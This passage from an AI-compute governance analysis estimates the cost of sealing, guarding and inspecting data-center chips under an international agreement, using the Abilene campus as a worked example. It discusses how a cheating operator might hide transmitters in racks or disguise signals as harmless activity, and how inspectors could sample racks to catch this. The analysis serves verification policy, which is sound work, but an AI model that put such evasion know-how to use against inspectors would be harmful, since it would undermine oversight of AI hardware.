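A private hall is the best arrangement for a tenant with enough chips to fill one. The verifier can put its cameras at a single door, and solid walls separate the tenant's equipment from its neighbors'. The verifier would still need access to the far side of those walls and control over what crosses them, including the shared cooling pipes. Small tenants can't fill a hall, since one of Abilene's 25-megawatt halls could hold eight tenants of 3 megawatts each. A landlord could group the tenants covered by the agreement in one hall, with a separate enclosure for each, and leave everyone else out of the inspections.

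Separate entrances would keep the regulated tenants' technicians away from the others, and the verifier would not have to sort through reader farms. They are easy to plan in a new building, but an existing hall may have no outside wall to put one in. The loading dock can stay shared if the chips arrive in sealed crates that inspectors open inside the hall.

Lease clauses could give inspectors the right to enter and attach seals, and could require the landlord to tell them before working on shared walls or pipes. But hyperscalers' leases often last ten years or more, and Steele reports that customers have already committed to 95 percent of the capacity under construction in North America. Clauses in new leases would therefore not cover most buildings for a decade.

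A government can get around this by changing the law. The 1998 US law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets officials seek a warrant if a company refuses an inspection. A similar law for data centers could cover both landlords and tenants, though it would probably need strict limits on what inspectors could record about the other tenants.

The remaining option is to move regulated chips out of shared buildings into single-tenant sites. Inspectors could count and test the chips during the move, and the other tenants would not have to deal with sealing or inspections. Finding space would take time. Steele puts North American vacancy at 1 percent and says tenants signing now are contracting for 2028. Landlords could speed this up by swapping tenants between buildings, but each swap would interrupt a tenant's computing.

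A business with four racks might prefer to give up its chips and rent computing from a cloud company that already has an inspected hall. That would make the verifier's work much easier, but it would also give a few large firms control of more of the world's AI computing.

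## What would it cost in money, inspectors and lost computing time?

If regulated chips end up mostly in single-tenant campuses, most of the cost of sealing AI facilities will come from sealing campuses like Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene campus cost $31.2 billion, or about $3.9 billion per building. Hardware makes up about $3.2 billion of each building's cost, at $4 million for each of roughly 790 racks.

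Lost computing time is expensive because the hardware is expensive. If the owner writes off the whole campus over five years, it costs $17 million a day whether or not the computers are working. That is about $2.1 million a day for a building, $900 an hour for a pod and $14 an hour for a machine with eight chips. These figures leave out electricity and lost sales, and a company racing a competitor would probably value a lost month more highly. They are still good enough to compare an inspector's salary with the cost of an idle rack.

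### Enclosures and filters

The parts for an eight-rack pod in Cankaya's design for the MIRI Technical Governance Team would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks inside. Parts for about 790 pods would cost $28–119 million. The sheet steel for one enclosure costs only about $310–445. Power filters probably cost the most, and their price is hard to estimate because manufacturers mostly make them to order by hand.

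Cankaya labels the estimate work in progress, and it assumes mass production for AI clusters worldwide, so a single campus ordering alone would probably pay more. The estimate also leaves out guards and inspections, and it must leave out most of the cost of the optical devices for pods that train a model together. These devices sell for hundreds of dollars each. If a pod needs 500 at $500 each, they cost $250,000, more than everything on the parts list. For the whole campus, that is about $200 million.

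If the labor to install the enclosures costs as much as the parts, the total is $56–238 million. On a campus that is already running, crews would also have to shut down pods to work around them. Shutting down each pod for one day would cost $17 million in idle hardware, and five days would cost $85 million.

### Building to SCIF standards

A company that wanted protection against spies, or a verifier that insisted on a sound building shell, would have to pay for the building too. The Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives planners a simple way to estimate the premium:

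extra cost per square foot = ordinary cost × (construction factor + security factor)

For a US facility of 50,000 square feet or more, the construction factor is 0.7 without radio shielding and 1.4 with it. The security factor, which covers work such as watching the builders, ranges from 0.8 to 1.3 depending on the threat. The guidance expired in 2014, but the factors can be applied to current prices. The Department of Defense's *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026) uses $503 per square foot for an ordinary office building in a worked example, and its discount for very large buildings lowers that to about $463. Multiplying that price by the sum of the two factors gives a SCIF premium of roughly $690 to $1,250 per square foot, or $2.7–4.8 billion for Abilene's eight buildings.

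That is probably too high for a data center. The Corps gives smaller buildings a higher factor, presumably because they have more wall per square foot of floor. An Abilene building is nearly ten times the minimum size for the Corps' top bracket, so it would have about a third as much wall per square foot as a building of the same shape at that minimum. The premium would fall to about $0.9 billion if all of it went into walls and doors. Shielding also has to cover the roof and floor, so the real figure should be between $0.9 billion and $4.8 billion.

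Trade figures fit within that range. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives about $500 per square foot for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average of $350 to $1,000. At $500 per square foot, Abilene's floor area would cost $1.9 billion, though that price seems to include what an ordinary room would have cost anyway.

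The same official model suggests how much more a distrustful outsider might pay. For a SCIF in an unfriendly country, with shielding and no American security staff nearby, the two factors add up to 5.1. At Abilene, that would come to about $9.2 billion, almost two-thirds of it for security labor. A verifier's costs should be lower because it would not need to ship in its own building materials, but it would also be paying its own people to watch a building site in a rival's country.

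Adding these features to a finished building could cost more than building them in. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, warns landlords that bringing an older SCIF up to the current rules may cost more than rebuilding it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also concludes that it is simpler and cheaper to include security from the start. Secure projects tend to overrun as well, as Y-12's new boundary did. The plant's new uranium building is now budgeted at $10.35 billion and due in January 2032, after delays that the Department of Energy blames partly on optimistic planning. It is a weaker comparison than the boundary because it needs nuclear-grade equipment that a data center doesn't.

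### Guards

In its *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy asks for $689 million for protective forces at the weapons sites. That is about $313,000 for each of a little over 2,200 officers, including training, weapons and vehicles. Guards make up just over half of a $1.3 billion security budget. Keeping account of the nuclear material takes $65 million, less than a tenth of the amount for guards.

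Abilene's guards would not need machine guns. The site would have 24 posts, with two at each of the eight buildings, four at the fence gates and four on patrol. At about five people per post, it would need 120 guards, who would cost $19 million a year at half the weapons-site rate. A force of 500, similar to those at Pantex and Y-12, would cost $157 million a year at the full rate. The operator already spends some of this money, so counting all of it overstates the cost of sealing.

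Data center companies are trying to employ fewer guards. Dunton describes operators replacing fixed guard posts with cameras, analytics and remote response. Baker and colleagues note that security cameras are already standard in data centers, so they aren't entirely a new cost. The verifier would still need its own cameras.

### Inspectors and false alarms

Each of the campus's roughly 70 daily repairs would need one inspector alongside the operator's two escorts, so the verifier would need to employ about 37 inspectors for repairs, half the number of escorts.

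Alarms could take even more time. If the listening device on each of the pods' roughly 50,000 power cables gave one false alarm a year, inspectors would have to handle about 140 alarms a day. At two hours each, that would require another 74 inspectors.

Dunton reports that AI analytics have cut nuisance alarms at data centers by up to 90 percent after a learning period. The same reduction at Abilene would leave about 14 alarms a day, enough work for eight inspectors. This estimate may be too optimistic, because ordinary security software mostly learns to ignore harmless activity, while a cheating operator would disguise its signal as harmless activity. A verifier could also make the devices less sensitive, but then stronger hidden signals would go unnoticed.

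Even 14 false alarms a day add up to about 5,000 a year. If the operator cheated once that year, one alarm in 5,000 would be real, and inspectors would have to give every alarm the same attention.

One control-room post staffed around the clock takes five people, and random checks might take another five. The full inspection team is about 55 people, or about 120 if false alarms can't be reduced. The operator would also need about 75 escorts. If each person costs $200,000 to $500,000 a year, including travel and housing, staffing costs $26 million to $98 million a year.

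### Downtime and delay

Waiting for an inspector costs little. If the wait adds four hours to each repair, the idle machines cost about $1.5 million a year across the campus. If opening an enclosure means stopping all eight racks in the pod for two hours, and the failed machine also waits a day, the cost rises to about $55 million.

Repairing pods on a 90-day schedule would save the campus at most about $85 million a year in staff and stoppages. But on average about 6 percent of the machines would be broken and waiting for repair, which is worth about $390 million a year. Even a 30-day schedule would idle about $130 million of hardware. An operator that had to buy spare capacity anyway would lose less, but at these prices hiring more inspectors is generally cheaper than leaving chips idle.

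Delays in opening a building are more expensive. Delaying each building by two weeks for a final inspection after the contractors leave would cost $240 million across the campus. SCIF-grade construction would probably take longer. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), a builder's guide, tells owners to allow time for ordering materials, testing the shielding and repairing it if it fails. Accreditation then takes more time. An extra one to three months per building would cost $0.5–1.5 billion.

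The strictest rule, keeping every chip out until the last builder had left, would have cost Abilene about $2.4 billion. An operator that knew about a delay in advance could reduce the loss by ordering its chips later.

### Checking a sample of racks

Seals and sensors can't show whether someone hid a transmitter inside a server before it arrived. Inspectors would have to take some of the hardware apart, and they can't do that to 6,300 racks. If they choose racks at random, and every check finds a flaw where there is one, the chance of finding at least one altered rack is

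P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of racks that the operator has altered and n is the number checked. Suppose the operator has altered 5 percent of them, or 315 racks. Checking ten finds at least one altered rack 40 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent takes 59 checks.

If inspectors destroy each rack they check, ten racks cost about $40 million and 59 cost about $236 million. If each check has only an even chance of finding the hidden part, inspectors need to check 119 racks instead of 59, which raises the cost to $476 million.

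Destroying smaller pieces doesn't by itself reduce the cost. A Blackwell rack has 18 trays of four chips each, and a tray costs about $220,000. If the operator altered one tray in each of the 315 racks, about one tray in 360 would be bad, and inspectors would have to destroy about 1,080 trays for a 95 percent chance of finding one. That would cost $240 million, about the same as before. Cankaya suggests concentrating on components that are cheap to replace and good hiding places, which saves money only if the inspectors guess the hiding places correctly. They could also X-ray parts and compare the images with a known-good example, as firms that look for counterfeit electronics do.

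Inspectors could also cut open some of the thousands of faulty parts that technicians would remove each year, which would avoid destroying working hardware. But the operator decides which machines to report as faulty, so these parts would not be a random sample.

Checking ten racks a year for five years would give inspectors a 92 percent chance of finding at least one of the 315, provided the operator left them in place. The same formula applies to alarms. If inspectors fully investigated a random tenth of alarms, they would have a 96 percent chance of investigating at least one of 30 set off by a hidden device.

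Cankaya isn't sure whether teardowns favor the inspector or the cheater, but expects that letting an inspection agency take hardware away would greatly change how a cheater weighs the risk. That seems right for an operator with a lot to lose, because even a 40 percent chance of exposure is a large risk to take for a hidden transmitter.

### The total

The table adds up the costs over five years. "Low" combines all the favorable assumptions and "high" all the unfavorable ones, so the real total should fall well inside the range.

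| Cost over five years | Low | High | What the range depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosures and filters, installed | $56 million | $238 million | Price of power filters |
| Optical devices | $0 | $200 million | Whether pods train models together |
| Pods shut during installation | $17 million | $85 million | One to five days per pod |
| Delay in opening buildings | $0 | $240 million | Up to two weeks per building |
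| Guards | $95 million | $785 million | 120 to 500 guards, and their cost |
| Inspectors and escorts | $130 million | $490 million | False alarms and cost per person |
| Repair downtime | $7 million | $275 million | Whether a repair stops the whole pod |
| Destructive checks | $0 | $200 million | None, or ten racks a year |
| **Sealed pods** | **$0.3 billion** | **$2.5 billion** | |
| SCIF-grade construction | $0.9 billion | $4.8 billion | Shielding, and how the premium shrinks with size |
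| Extra delay for SCIF-grade work | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | One to three months per building |
| **Sealed pods in SCIF-grade buildings** | **$1.7 billion** | **$8.9 billion** | |

Sealing the pods would cost 1 to 8 percent as much as the campus, or about $40 million to $310 million for each $3.9 billion building. With SCIF-grade construction, the range rises to 5 to 29 percent. That construction is the largest item, and a verifier who trusts the pod enclosures, which are among the smaller items, may not need it. The choice of boundary therefore affects the budget more than the price of any device.

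Data center companies currently spend much less on protection. Dunton puts physical security at 5 percent or less of build budgets, which exclude chips, and sometimes under 1 percent at the largest companies. Subtracting the racks from Epoch AI's total leaves about $6 billion for Abilene's land, buildings and equipment, while AIM Research has put the buildout at $15 billion. One to 5 percent of those figures is $60–750 million. Sealing the pods would add one-off costs of $73–763 million, roughly doubling the operator's initial security budget.

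Guarding, inspecting and repairing Abilene's sealed pods would cost $47–350 million a year, or 0.8 to 5.6 percent of the campus's $6.2 billion annual cost. The high end is roughly the same share as the Department of Energy's request for security at its nuclear weapons plants, which is 4.8 percent of its weapons budget.

### How the cost grows with the campus

A square site of area A needs a fence of length 4√A, so larger sites need less fence per acre. By this formula, the 96-acre Colossus 1 needs about 85 feet of fence per acre, Abilene needs 28 and Meta's 2,700-acre Hyperion would need 16.

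Most of the costs in the table grow in proportion to the number of racks. Twice as many racks need twice as many enclosures, inspectors and escorts, and break down twice as often. If a campus doubled in size and only the guard force grew as slowly as the fence, sealing would cost about 9 percent less per rack.

Sampling is an exception because the number of checks needed depends on the share of racks altered, not on the total. On any large campus, 59 checks would very likely find at least one altered rack if 5 percent had been altered. As with missing chips, this advantage disappears if the cheater needs to alter only a fixed number of racks.

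Denser hardware could reduce costs more than size does. With 600-kilowatt racks, Abilene would have only about 170 pods. Each pod would need heavier filters and more cooling, and an hour of downtime would cost more, but inspectors would have far fewer doors and enclosures to check.

### Too much work for inspectors?

Supporters argue that AI computing is concentrated enough to make inspection manageable. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* roughly estimates that inspecting the most advanced chips would cost about as much as the IAEA's verification work, or less. There are probably fewer sites to visit, and governments could keep the number down by limiting how many AI data centers they authorize. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, and perhaps only randomly chosen chips or racks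 to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would create this concentration by moving all large groups of chips into monitored facilities.

Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about visiting every data center. They count hundreds or thousands of medium and large ones, and cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power was used for work other than AI. They suggest tracking the chips instead, because inspectors working from a list of buildings would spend much of their time in places with no AI chips.

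Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates physical inspection as usable today but calls it "labour-intensive" and notes that it can't provide continuous monitoring. The Abilene figures support these objections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, as a possible model. Eighteen visits would be plenty for counting chips and testing a sample, but they couldn't cover the roughly 25,500 times a year that technicians would open Abilene's pods.

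The disagreement is largely about what the inspectors would do. Spot checks at a few dozen large sites would need a modest staff, and the comparison with the IAEA seems reasonable for that. But watching every repair would take 55 inspectors per campus, or 275 for five campuses like Abilene, as many as the IAEA's entire core group of traveling inspectors. Governments could afford this, since even at $500,000 each the 275 would cost less than $140 million a year. Recruiting them would be harder, because they would have to know AI hardware well enough to notice a suspicious repair, and AI companies are competing for the same people.

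Tamper-resistant controls in the chips could eventually replace some inspections. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop these controls, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. Abilene's current chips would probably be worn out or obsolete by then.
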